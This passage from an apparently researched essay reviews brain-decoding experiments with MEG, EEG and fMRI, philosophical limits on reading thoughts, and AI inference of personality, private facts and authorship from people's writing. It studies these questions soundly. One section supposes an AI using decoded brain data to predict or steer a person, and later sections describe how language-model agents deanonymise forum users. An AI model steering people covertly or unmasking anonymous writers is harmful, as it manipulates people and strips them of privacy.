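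Brain2Qwerty's mean word error rate was 39%, compared with 55% for the encoder alone. For the best participant it was 22%, and about half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. According to The Decoder, implanted systems for typing get below 2%. They also need much less calibration. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) decoded attempted finger movements accurately with as few as 30 calibration sentences, whereas each Brain2Qwerty volunteer typed about 2,400.

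Reports differ on whether the system works in real time. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) called it capable of real-time decoding. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reported that the models produce nothing until a full typing session has finished, and The Decoder also wrote that the system did not yet work in real time.

The volunteers were moving their fingers to type, and most of the useful signal came from the motor cortex, which controls those movements. A camera above the keyboard could have recovered the same text. If someone thinks of an angry reply to an email and then types a polite one, a decoder of this kind should produce the polite one. The experiment shows how much detail about movement MEG can capture, but it does not test whether MEG can detect anything the person keeps private.

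The team automated part of the work on v2 by giving three agents running the language model Claude Opus 4.6 the job of lowering the error rate. According to The Decoder, the agents found settings that helped every participant and worked better than those from a standard optimisation method. When the team gave them a more open-ended task, their code changes crashed most of the runs. Later models handle long programming tasks much better, so that failure is a poor guide to what AI could contribute now.

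### How accuracy grows with data

Zhang, Levy and colleagues found that accuracy improved log-linearly with the amount of data. This means that if doubling the data reduces the error by ten percentage points, reducing it by another ten requires doubling the data again.

*Text Without Typing* gives approximate character error rates for the encoder of 50% after 20 hours of recordings and 25% after 90. On a logarithmic line through those two data points, each doubling of recording time lowers the error rate by about 11.5 percentage points, so it would be 13.5% at 180 hours and 2% at 360.

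Those amounts are within reach of a large company with paid volunteers. But the line would hit zero at about 405 hours, and an error rate cannot go below zero, so the curve must flatten somewhere. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) discusses a standard formula that allows for this:

L(x) = c + A x^(−α)

L is the error after training on an amount of data x, A and α are constants that set how fast it falls, and c is a floor. If the missing information never reaches the sensors, c stays above zero however much data researchers collect. Over a short range, such as 20 to 90 hours, this curve can look just like a logarithmic one, so the Brain2Qwerty results don't show how low the floor is. Tang and colleagues already saw diminishing returns from additional training sessions in their fMRI work.

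Better analysis can extract more from existing recordings. *LibriBrain100* (2026) provides 100 hours of MEG from 32 people who listened to stories, and includes a word-ranking task with a 50-word vocabulary. A random ranking would put the right word in the top ten 20% of the time. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reached 64%, averaged over four collections of recordings, about 17 percentage points better than the previous system. Some of the gain came from correcting mistakes in earlier code, and some from training a better rule for choosing words from the same features.

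*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), which had participants read the same sentences on different days, found that extra recordings improved decoding only when the added sentences came from the same set as the test sentences. No one could prepare such a set in advance for a person's free thoughts.

### EEG results on reading, silent speech and images

EEG matters more for everyday mind reading than its accuracy suggests, because it is cheap and people can wear it at home. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) tested how much can be decoded from EEG with a very large amount of data from one person. The participant read Sherlock Holmes stories for about 49 hours, one word at a time, with 19 dry electrodes on the scalp. The software changed the font, colour and size at random so that each word did not always look the same.

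For each word, the decoder ranked candidates from a pool of 512 presentations. The right word appeared in the top ten more often than chance, even for rare words, and performance rose log-linearly with no sign of levelling off. Removing the electrodes at the back of the head, near the visual areas, cut the gain for individual words by about a third, so some of the signal probably came from seeing the word.

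Marquardt and colleagues argue that nobody can collect equivalent labelled data for a spontaneous inner monologue. To label the recordings, someone would need to know what the person was thinking at each instant, which would require the decoder that researchers are trying to build. Asking people afterwards loses the timing, and cueing them mixes the thought with the response to the cue. Both procedures are also too slow and boring to yield the many hours of recordings that a decoder would probably need.

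Tests of inner speech support this. Marquardt and colleagues cite an experiment in which one person worked through the same five words in different ways. Decoders identified the words 30 to 40% of the time during silent reading, where chance was 20%, but did essentially no better than chance on inner speech. Suva, Sajin and colleagues (2026), in *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora*, report somewhat better results. Their decoders identified 39.5% of silent words in a dataset with four choices, and 20.6% and 25.5% in two datasets with eight. If errors fall evenly across the wrong words, 39.5% accuracy with four choices conveys about 0.07 of the two bits needed to identify each word.

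Even that figure may be too high. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) tested two neural networks on the same four-word recordings, but held out a whole session from each person for the test. Both networks scored 25%, which is chance level for four words. Suva and colleagues had divided each person's data into five parts and tested on each in turn. If this put trials from the same session in both the training and test data, their decoder could have used features of the session unrelated to the word, such as the position of the electrodes. The two studies also used different software, so this is only a possible explanation of the gap.

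Suva and colleagues tried ten kinds of decoder, from small networks to a large pretrained model, and all performed about equally well. This suggests that the signal and the amount of data limit performance, and that a more capable model would extract little more from these recordings.

Results for images look much more impressive. In the usual EEG benchmark, participants see pictures in quick succession and the decoder must identify or redraw them. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) explains that each person sees each of the 200 test images 80 times and researchers average the responses, which should reduce the noise about ninefold. A comparable MEG benchmark repeats each test image 12 times. On that benchmark, *Autoregressive Visual Decoding from EEG Signals* (2026) reports picking the right image out of 200 between 21% and 27% of the time, depending on the person. Chance is 0.5%, so the recordings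 clearly contain information about what people see. Nobody has shown that the same method could recover a picture that someone imagines once.

### Learning from other people's brains

A decoder that could learn everything it needs from volunteers would require no calibration data from the target. Pooling data from several people helps in some tasks. In one Brain2Qwerty comparison, the median participant's word error rate was 66.5% when the decoder trained on that person alone and 47.8% when it trained on all nine. But each of the nine had supplied hours of typing. *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) likewise trains a model on other people's responses to speech and then specialises it to the individual.

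Transfer to a new person is harder, particularly for silent speech. The EEG study of imagined speech across people found that decoders fell to chance on anyone whose data they had not trained on. MEG may do better. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) maps responses to imagined speech onto the responses that heard speech would produce, then applies a decoder that works across people. This method beat its controls, but it identified only about half as many words correctly as it did for heard speech.

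Brain foundation models are meant to make this kind of transfer routine. Like the speech decoder BIT, these large networks learn from unlabelled recordings of many people before being adapted to a specific task. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, report that the recordings come from hospitals, research archives, wearable devices and implants.

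Such models can need very few labelled examples for medical tasks like detecting Alzheimer's disease, but this does not carry over easily to decoding thoughts. A disease affects hours of recordings, while a silent word lasts a fraction of a second, and *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* notes that no outward behaviour marks when it begins. Suva and colleagues tested a large pretrained model on inner speech and found that it did no better than much smaller networks.

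### What covert or remote reading would need

To read someone covertly, a system would need a sensor that the person does not notice or wears for another reason. The most realistic candidate is an EEG headband bought for sleep or meditation. It could record for hundreds of hours, and its maker could pair the recordings with what the wearer was reading or hearing on a phone. The paired data might reveal roughly what kind of text the wearer was reading, but the phone would already have that information. Present EEG decoders recover almost nothing of inner speech.

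MEG and fMRI provide better signals, but nobody could use either without the person noticing. An fMRI scanner is a magnet weighing several tonnes, and the person has to lie still inside it. A patient who agreed to a scan for medical reasons might watch silent films in the scanner and unknowingly supply the data needed to align a decoder to their brain. The decoder would then work only during further scans, and would return a loose paraphrase of whatever the patient was paying attention to.

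Meta's researchers think newer MEG sensors that work at room temperature could lead to clinical use. The Decoder reports that Brain2Qwerty performed almost as well with half its sensors, so a lighter helmet may be practical. The helmet would still need protection from outside magnetic fields.

Reading a brain from across a room is much harder. EEG electrodes need to touch the scalp or sit very close to it. The brain's magnetic field extends into the air, but it weakens with at least the square of the distance. Moving a sensor from 4 centimetres to 1 metre from the active neurons makes the signal more than 600 times weaker, so 100 femtotesla becomes less than 0.2. That is below the noise of the best MEG sensors, even inside a shielded room. Outside a shielded room, the sensor would also have to separate the signal from the fields of every phone, cable and moving piece of metal nearby, and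 from those of other people's brains.

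## Whether a decoded signal amounts to a thought

When a decoder prints "I need my glasses" while a volunteer sits silently, the text alone does not show that a machine has read a thought. The decoder's language model might have produced the sentence by itself, or a different mental state might have caused the same brain activity. The volunteer might also have been following an instruction to think those words. Experimenters can test the language model's contribution fairly easily. The other possibilities are harder to rule out, and some philosophers doubt that brain data could ever be enough to establish what a person is thinking.

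### Separating the recording from the language model

The sentence about glasses is a real output. *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how the research group RuxyTrace obtained it from archived recordings by Kunz and colleagues. In these recordings, a paralysed volunteer silently said short sentences drawn from a 50-word vocabulary. RuxyTrace trained a small neural network to convert the signals from 128 electrodes into lists of numbers, then fed these into the eighteenth of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an existing language model. Qwen needed no retraining.

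Out of 100 sentences, the system reproduced 21 exactly and got one word wrong in another 23. On average, about half the words were right. The researchers then gave the system brain activity from a different sentence each time, and no output matched its target exactly. This swap broke only the link between each recording and its sentence, leaving the language model, the vocabulary and the general character of the signal unchanged. If Qwen had just been producing common phrases, its output would have been right about as often after the swap as before. Zero matches in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, far below 21%, so the exact matches did depend on the recordings.

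Swapping the recordings does not show that every word came from the brain. Once the recording has made "I need my" likely, the language model can narrow down the next words. RuxyTrace also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which reproduced noticeably fewer sentences exactly, so the score depends partly on the choice of language model. The figure for individual words needs its own comparison with swapped recordings, because words such as "I" and "my" will sometimes match by chance. The swap also cannot distinguish silent speech from reading, because the volunteers saw each sentence on a screen.

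RuxyTrace tested for meaning by having Qwen choose the right description of each sentence from four options. Qwen chose correctly 62 times in 100 when it first wrote out a transcription, but only 25 times in 100, the chance level, when it did not. Getting 49 sentences right and guessing the rest would also give a score of about 62. Qwen transcribed 44 sentences with at most one wrong word, which is close to 49, so it probably worked out the meaning by reading its own transcripts. Perhaps the motor cortex carries more information about how words sound than about what they mean. Or the small network may have learned to produce output that Qwen could use only for transcription.

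*MindAlign* (Liu, Kobayashi and Nishida, 2026) used a different control, replacing the brain data with random noise. Five people looked at photographs in an fMRI scanner and silently described them in Japanese. The decoder received both the brain data and the photograph, and the researchers compared its output with descriptions the participants wrote afterwards. On BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning, the average was 0.755 with the real brain data and still 0.724 with noise. BLEU, a measure based on shared runs of words, fell further, from 0.155 to 0.094. The brain data helped with every participant, but anyone who saw only the 0.755 would badly overestimate how much. Noise is also a weaker control than a swap, because it looks nothing like a real recording and may worsen the output for that reason alone.

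A language model can make a transcript easier to read but less faithful. In Meta's typing experiment, adding one lowered the share of wrong words but raised the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%, according to The Decoder. For the participant with the worst results, the system decoded a sentence that began "cars are not allowed" as "had she not fallen down the stairs".

### Reasoning backwards from brain activity

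Even output that depends on the recording may be wrong about the person's state of mind, because several mental states can produce the same brain activity. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental state from brain activity "reverse inference", which the psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed in a 2006 article. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) summarises his argument that activity in a brain region does not prove that a particular mental process took place. The activity can still be informative if we know how selective the region is and how likely the process was beforehand.

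Suppose a pattern appears in 80% of the moments when a person is afraid and in 30% of the moments when they are not, and that they are afraid 10% of the time. In 1,000 moments, the pattern will appear in 80 of the 100 fearful ones and 270 of the 900 others. Someone who sees the pattern should therefore put the probability of fear at 80 out of 350:

P(state | pattern) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23

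The pattern has more than doubled the probability, but fear is still unlikely. The table shows what happens when the figures change.

| Pattern appears with the state | Pattern appears without it | Probability of the state beforehand | Probability after seeing the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 23% |
| 99% | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| 80% | 3% | 10% | 75% |
| 80% | 30% | 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 3% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

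Catching almost every case of fear barely helps, but cutting false alarms to a tenth makes the pattern fairly good evidence. Decoders that combine many electrodes or voxels can reduce false alarms this much, because two states that activate the same region may still produce different patterns within it. Laboratory results can mislead, as the fourth row shows: if experimenters frighten people in half of the trials, a mediocre decoder looks useful, but it will do much worse in ordinary life, where fear is less common. The last row applies to rare thoughts, such as a plan to report a crime, which may be the ones an observer most wants to find.

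Watching for longer also helps, because three independent observations of the original pattern would raise the probability of fear to 68%. But observations of one person are rarely independent. If coffee produces the same pattern as fear, a person who has just drunk coffee may show that pattern all morning.

Low false-alarm rates are difficult to establish. RuxyTrace tested its own version of the mental password from the earlier inner-speech study. The imagined phrase unlocked the decoder in 35 of 47 attempts, and the decoder stayed locked for all 33 recordings that should not have unlocked it. With only 33 recordings, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. At that rate, someone who silently says 1,000 sentences a day would unlock the decoder by accident about 90 times a day.

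### Labels that only the person can supply

Researchers can't find out how often a pattern accompanies fear unless they know when the person was afraid, and usually they have to ask. Genetic Literacy Project's *Radical advances in mind reading technology* (2023) quotes the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who points out that self-reports do not directly measure what people experienced. A decoder trained on these reports learns to predict what people say about their experience, including any mistakes they regularly make.

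The labels in the Japanese experiment show how loosely a label can match a person's thoughts. Participants spent eight seconds silently describing a whole picture and then eight seconds on each of three objects in it. After the scan they wrote one description per picture, and Liu and colleagues used it as the label for all four periods. The label for a period spent thinking about a dog's collar might therefore have described the dog, the park and the people in the background.

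One reply is that researchers can take labels from the stories or videos they choose, rather than from reports, as in the fMRI studies described earlier. They can also check a guess against later behaviour, such as the joystick movements in the arrow-memory task. This works for thoughts that lead to action, but a passing daydream may leave no behaviour to check against.

A decoder also needs data from the individual, even when the stimuli are known. Antipov reports that RuxyTrace's small network needed about a thousand recordings from one person, who had to say sentences made of words already in the system's vocabulary.

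### How the task shapes the thought

Labelling a decoded signal as a thought assumes that the thought existed before it was decoded. In a 2026 article that Horiuchi discusses, Han and Chen argue that the task, the calibration and the person's cooperation or resistance help to produce what a brain-computer interface decodes. On this view, a decoder's output describes an interaction between a person and a device. Horiuchi concludes that a record of that interaction should accompany the output, so that anyone using the output can judge what it means.

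An experiment at Yale gives the argument some support. According to UA.News' *Yale participants learned to control a game with thoughts*, volunteers in an fMRI scanner learned to steer a game character with their brain activity. As they practised, their activity reorganised, even in regions that the interface did not use. By the end, the decoder was partly measuring a skill that the experiment had taught. However, people learned within an hour only if the interface relied on patterns their brains already tended to produce, so the experiment could reshape existing activity but not impose arbitrary patterns.

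The choice of task also explains much of the difference between good and bad results in decoding inner speech. Asking people to count shapes puts their thinking into a few short words in a predictable order. Kunz and colleagues also used open-ended prompts, which imposed no such order. Setting a counting task would not help an observer who wants to know what is on someone's mind.

### Thoughts without words

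Baron and Judge (2024) argue in *Can AI read our minds?* that real mind reading would require a precise one-to-one match between mental states and brain states. A device would have to distinguish seeing a red rose from smelling one, imagining one, or thinking that red roses are your mother's favourite. They point out that an implant can move a cursor without meeting this standard, because it only needs to detect activity that tends to accompany the intention to move. Some of that activity may belong to planning or memory.

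A decoder doesn't need a one-to-one match between brain states and thoughts. If twenty different brain states can underlie the same thought, a decoder can learn to treat all twenty alike. It has difficulty when two different thoughts produce the same recording, and researchers can measure how often that happens. Baron and Judge also doubt that a scan would reveal which face someone was seeing, but existing decoders can already pick out particular pictures from a large set, although they usually need several viewings of each.

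Their point about language is harder to answer. Even a perfect decoder of the stories people tell silently in their heads would miss most of mental life, which mixes perceptions, memories and expectations. Horikawa's captions partly answer this, because the person does not have to put anything into words, but the captions leave out much of what the person thinks about the scene.

### Facts outside the head

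Some philosophers hold that even a complete record of the brain would not be enough to determine the content of a thought. In 1975 Hilary Putnam asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A man on Earth in 1750, before anyone knew that water was H₂O, has an exact duplicate there. When they say "water", the man refers to H₂O and his duplicate to the other liquid, although their brains are in the same state. Putnam concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. Others, including Tyler Burge, extended the argument from words to thoughts.

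The same problem arises in ordinary cases. A decoder that outputs "tell Sarah tonight" does not reveal which Sarah the person means, and a better scanner might not help, but a system with access to the person's messages could probably work it out. The missing facts often make no difference to predicting what someone will do, since both of Putnam's men will walk to the lake when they are thirsty.

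### When the decoder and the person disagree

If a decoder's output contradicts what a person reports, it is not obvious which to believe. L. J. Meier discusses this conflict in *Losing introspective authority* (2026) and expects brain decoding to confront people with the contents of their own minds.

A decoder can be more reliable than the reports used to train it if the mistakes in those reports are random, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many training examples. Consistent mistakes do not. If someone always describes their anxiety as hunger, the decoder will learn to label it as hunger too. Suppose a person correctly reports which of two equally likely states they are in 90% of the time, while a decoder is right 95% of the time and errs independently. When they disagree, the decoder is right in 68% of cases. If the decoder's accuracy is only 75%, it is right in 25% of disagreements.

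People are probably much better than any present decoder at reporting words they silently said a moment ago. When a device labels their attention or mood, they may reasonably dispute the category it uses. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Power to Define Mental States*, a thesis from Emory University, argues that a label such as "distracted" is a judgment based on assumptions that engineers built into the device. A student who ignores the teacher to work on a harder problem may count as distracted under one definition and as deeply attentive under another, and more accurate brain data would not settle which definition to use.

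### Which objections would matter to an AI

These objections mainly limit the use of the word "reading", which an AI would not need to define to try to predict or steer someone. It could use an output that is not a one-to-one match, or one that describes a thought partly shaped by the task. The Twin Earth objection would matter little if the AI knew enough about the person's surroundings.

False alarms and missing labels are practical obstacles. Without reliable labels, the AI couldn't train a decoder properly or measure how often the decoder was wrong. It would also need the person's cooperation to get much of the training data. A decoder of inner speech would miss anything the person did not put into words.

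The AI would also have to ask what the brain data added to its other evidence. If T is the thought, C the context it already knows and R the recording, the average gain in information is the resulting fall in entropy:

gain = H(T | C) − H(T | C, R)

Suppose someone's emails already make it 90% likely that they intend to refuse a request. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so even a perfect decoder could add no more than that on average.

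A wrong inference can still affect the person it describes. Horiuchi imagines an employer who receives a score labeling a job applicant emotionally unstable. In one version the score comes from a wearable device that records neural signals, and in the other from the applicant's writing and old online posts. In either case, the applicant could be rejected even if the score is wrong.

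## Inferring what people think from their words and behaviour

A score based on an applicant's writing and old posts, like the one in Horiuchi's example, depends on comparing the applicant with other people. A developer collects text, clicks, location records, voice recordings or video from many people, along with something already known about each person, such as their answers to a questionnaire. A model learns which features of the data tend to go with which answers, then applies those patterns to someone new. Large language models can often do this without special training, because they have already learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people.

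### Personality from text

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, could estimate these traits from Facebook posts. The 1,000 users had each completed a 100-item questionnaire. The models scored each user from 1 to 5 on every trait, based on the user's 200 most recent posts.

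The correlation between the models' scores and the users' own averaged .29, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, here about 8%. If both sets are normally distributed, the correlation r also gives the chance of correctly placing someone above or below average on a trait:

P(correct) = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

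A correlation of .29 means sorting 59% of people correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is little help in judging any one person, but an advertiser sorting a million people would get about 94,000 more of them right than by tossing a coin. Facebook friends did no better in Peters and Matz's data, where their ratings of 68 of the users correlated .30 with the users' own. However, the sample was small and the friends had filled in only a ten-item questionnaire.

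Later studies disagree about how much newer models improve on this. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score personality from people's spontaneous streams of thought or daily video diaries. The average of the seven models' scores agreed best with self-reports, and did so about as well as, or better than, friends and relatives had in earlier research. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell what kind of person you are* says AI may understand people better than those closest to them, but acknowledges that the study, of just over 160 people, did not directly compare AI with friends or family.

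Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, got much worse results from 518 interview transcripts averaging almost 3,000 words. GPT-5 mini, working from instructions alone, had a correlation of .16 on its best trait and close to zero on most others. The team also trained a different model on 80% of the participants. When tested on the rest, it reached a correlation of .72 for conscientiousness but still could not predict openness.

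The .72 may be misleading because the interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and the questions varied between groups. A model could score well by recognising the group and predicting its typical level of conscientiousness. In a separate test, a simpler model did no better when trained on 414 people than on 82. That would fit this explanation, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that a fixed software setting may have been responsible.

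A system that can ask questions infers personality better than one limited to old posts. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) reports an average correlation of .44 for a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to draw out information about personality.

| Evidence | Correlation with self-report | Variation accounted for | Correct on above or below average |
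|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, no special training, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | .16 | 2% | 55% |
| Facebook posts, average of five traits (Peters and Matz) | .29 | 8% | 59% |
| Chatbot that asks about personality, average (Peters and colleagues) | .44 | 20% | 65% |
| Interviews, special training, best trait (Zhu and colleagues) | .72 | 52% | 75% |

Ordinary chats also contain some of this information. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, to sort each person into one of three levels on every trait. It beat chance in several cases, but not all. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, its accuracy peaked at 61% and improved with longer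 histories. A current model might do better. Conscientiousness was the hardest trait to predict from chats but the easiest from the interviews, so the results do not show that some traits are always easier to predict than others.

### Private facts from ordinary posts

Facts such as where someone lives are easier to infer than personality, because a single remark can reveal them. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), a Reddit user complained about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. The team looked for eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status, in 520 Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it was 240 times as fast as human readers at roughly a hundredth of the cost.

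The researchers had established the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, with the help of search engines, and found 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes. The 85% figure therefore covers only facts that a careful person could work out. The models' main advantage over a human investigator was that they could do the same work on a huge number of people.

Success rates have hardly changed since, although the tests differ. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.6% on one set of user histories and 86.7% on a synthetic benchmark. Its system also cites the posts behind more than 98% of its inferences, so a user could rewrite those few posts instead of deleting their whole history. Other systems look for far more than eight attributes, and the one in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) inferred an average of 86 per Reddit user.

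A language model can infer some personal details from people's chat histories even after the messages stating them are removed. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender or similar details, then had a language model infer these from the rest. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the information about country and gender.

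The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who used fluent English were American. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Like the language prior in a brain decoder, the stereotypes filled gaps in the evidence with whatever was common in the training data. Such a system is least accurate about people who are unusual for their group, and its output does not show which people those are.

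### Naming anonymous writers

Enough facts of this kind can identify a person. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information (log₂ 8,000,000,000). A fact that is true of a fraction p of people supplies −log₂ p bits, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains. A birthday supplies about 8.5 bits, a person's sex 1, and residence in a particular town of 10,000 people 19.6. Together they leave about 14 candidates, and an occupation that one person in twenty has would probably leave just one. The bits add up only when the facts are independent, so a person's star sign adds nothing if you already know their birthday.

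Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web access could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and in most other cases made no guess. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The team thinks a skilled investigator could have used the same clues but might have needed hours per person.

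People who link an account to their real name are not trying to hide, so the risk is probably lower than 67% for someone who is. People who have written more are also easier to identify. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles and tried to match them. When the system was set so that 90% of its guesses were correct, it matched 3% of people whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with at least ten.

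In practice, an investigator may not know whether an anonymous writer is among the candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues calculate the share of identifications that would be correct as

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the fraction of writers who have a match among the candidates. Of those writers, T is the fraction the system matches correctly and W is the fraction it matches to the wrong person. F is the fraction of writers without a match for whom it still names somebody. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one writer in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9% of the matches with 90% precision.

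That estimate holds only if F is about one in a million or less, but the team tested the system on only 5,000 writers who had no match. Even if it had made no false identifications among them, F could be as high as one in 1,700, in which case fewer than 2% of its identifications would be correct. The method clearly works when a match probably exists, but nobody has shown that it could search a whole population for a few people without mostly identifying the wrong ones.

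In a newer study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

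These results depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably encountered in training. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 how familiar it was with various authors. It then correctly attributed 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known, but fewer than 2% of texts by those it had rated as completely unknown. Extra reasoning helped most when the model knew a person's writing slightly, but it needed some familiarity to work with. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For very familiar users, it rose only from 88% to 89%.

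People who have already published a lot are hard to protect. Deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models, and Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a text before publication helped only partly. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) proposes rewriting an account's entire history together, because clues spread over many posts can still link accounts. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads, but they are less hopeful about having AI models refuse to help, since the individual steps look like ordinary summarising and searching.

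### Moods and faces

Moods change faster than personality, so a system has to keep observing a person to track their mood. Horiuchi cites a study in which Balliu and colleagues used data that smartphones collected in the background to predict how the severity of each participant's depression rose and fell. Comparing people with their own past removes some ambiguity. Someone who rarely leaves the house may be depressed or may just work from home, but if they used to go out every day, the change is more informative. A model that makes these predictions has to be trained on repeated mood ratings, much as a brain decoder needs calibration data. It can track how depressed a person is, but not what they are depressed about.

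Video can show a person's facial expressions. Horiuchi reports that facial movements sometimes accompany particular emotions, but that research does not support treating an expression as a reliable and specific sign of an emotion in every context. People also scowl when they are concentrating, and angry people often keep a straight face. False alarms weaken this evidence, as they did for the brain pattern for fear, and a sharper camera would not prevent them. It would help more to know the context, such as that the person had just received a parking fine.

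### Predicting a particular person's choices

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts what people will choose, rather than inferring facts about them such as whether they are anxious or where they live. The team trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on written records of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than specialised psychological models did.

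Centaur makes each prediction after processing the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Critics found that it still predicted well in some tasks after they removed the instructions, which suggests that it relies partly on people's habits, such as repeating their last answer. This makes Centaur a weaker explanation of how people think, but a system built only to predict them could still use those habits. A greater limitation is that people in the experiments chose among a few known options, often many times, whereas someone deciding whether to resign has no set list of options and no long record of similar choices.

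In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The simulations matched 69% of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Simulations based only on demographic details such as age and sex were 71% as accurate.

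Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues got much weaker results in 2025. They built "digital twins", simulations based on people's answers to several hundred earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's response and their twin's averaged about .2. By the formula above, a twin would correctly predict whether someone's response was above or below average 56% of the time. The detailed personal data helped the twins capture relative differences between people but did little to improve predictions of a specific person's exact answers.

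Some of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measured success. If 80% of people oppose a policy, a model that answers "oppose" for everyone will be right 80% of the time without showing how one person differs from another. Correlation measures how well a model predicts those differences, so it is more relevant to predicting how a particular person will respond. The tasks also differed. People often have settled opinions on social survey questions, whereas many of the twins' studies put people in new situations.

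### Theory of mind in machines

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the user profiles behind most online recommendations. A profile predicts lasting preferences from past purchases, while theory of mind concerns passing states, such as a shopper's hesitation over a particular coat.

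A standard test uses a story about a false belief. Anna puts some chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. The question is where Anna will look when she returns. The correct answer is the drawer, and reaching it requires separating what Anna believes from what is true. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute over how language models handle such stories. Michal Kosinski and others reported that models performed comparably to people. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to a story could make a model fail. In one version, the container was transparent, but the model answered as if the character could not see inside. This suggested that it had learned the usual form of the story and was not working out what the character knew. Models also scored below people on several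 later benchmarks.

Those failures involved models from 2022 to 2024, which far more capable ones have since replaced. But Wang and colleagues describe a criticism that would apply even if a model scored perfectly. The tests use invented, unchanging scenarios about third parties, whereas a real conversation partner may hide relevant facts or change their mind. The author of a story also decides which answer is correct, but there may be no answer to check against when a model infers a real person's unspoken belief.

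To get round this, Doering and colleagues simulated pedestrians walking to 24 destinations. Each pedestrian had preferences, and some wrongly believed that certain places were closed. The researchers trained a model to infer these preferences and beliefs from the pedestrians' routes. If a pedestrian stopped going to a favourite place, for example, that was evidence that they thought it was closed. The researchers could check the inferred beliefs because they had programmed the true ones. When they changed an inferred preference inside the model, its predicted destinations shifted accordingly.

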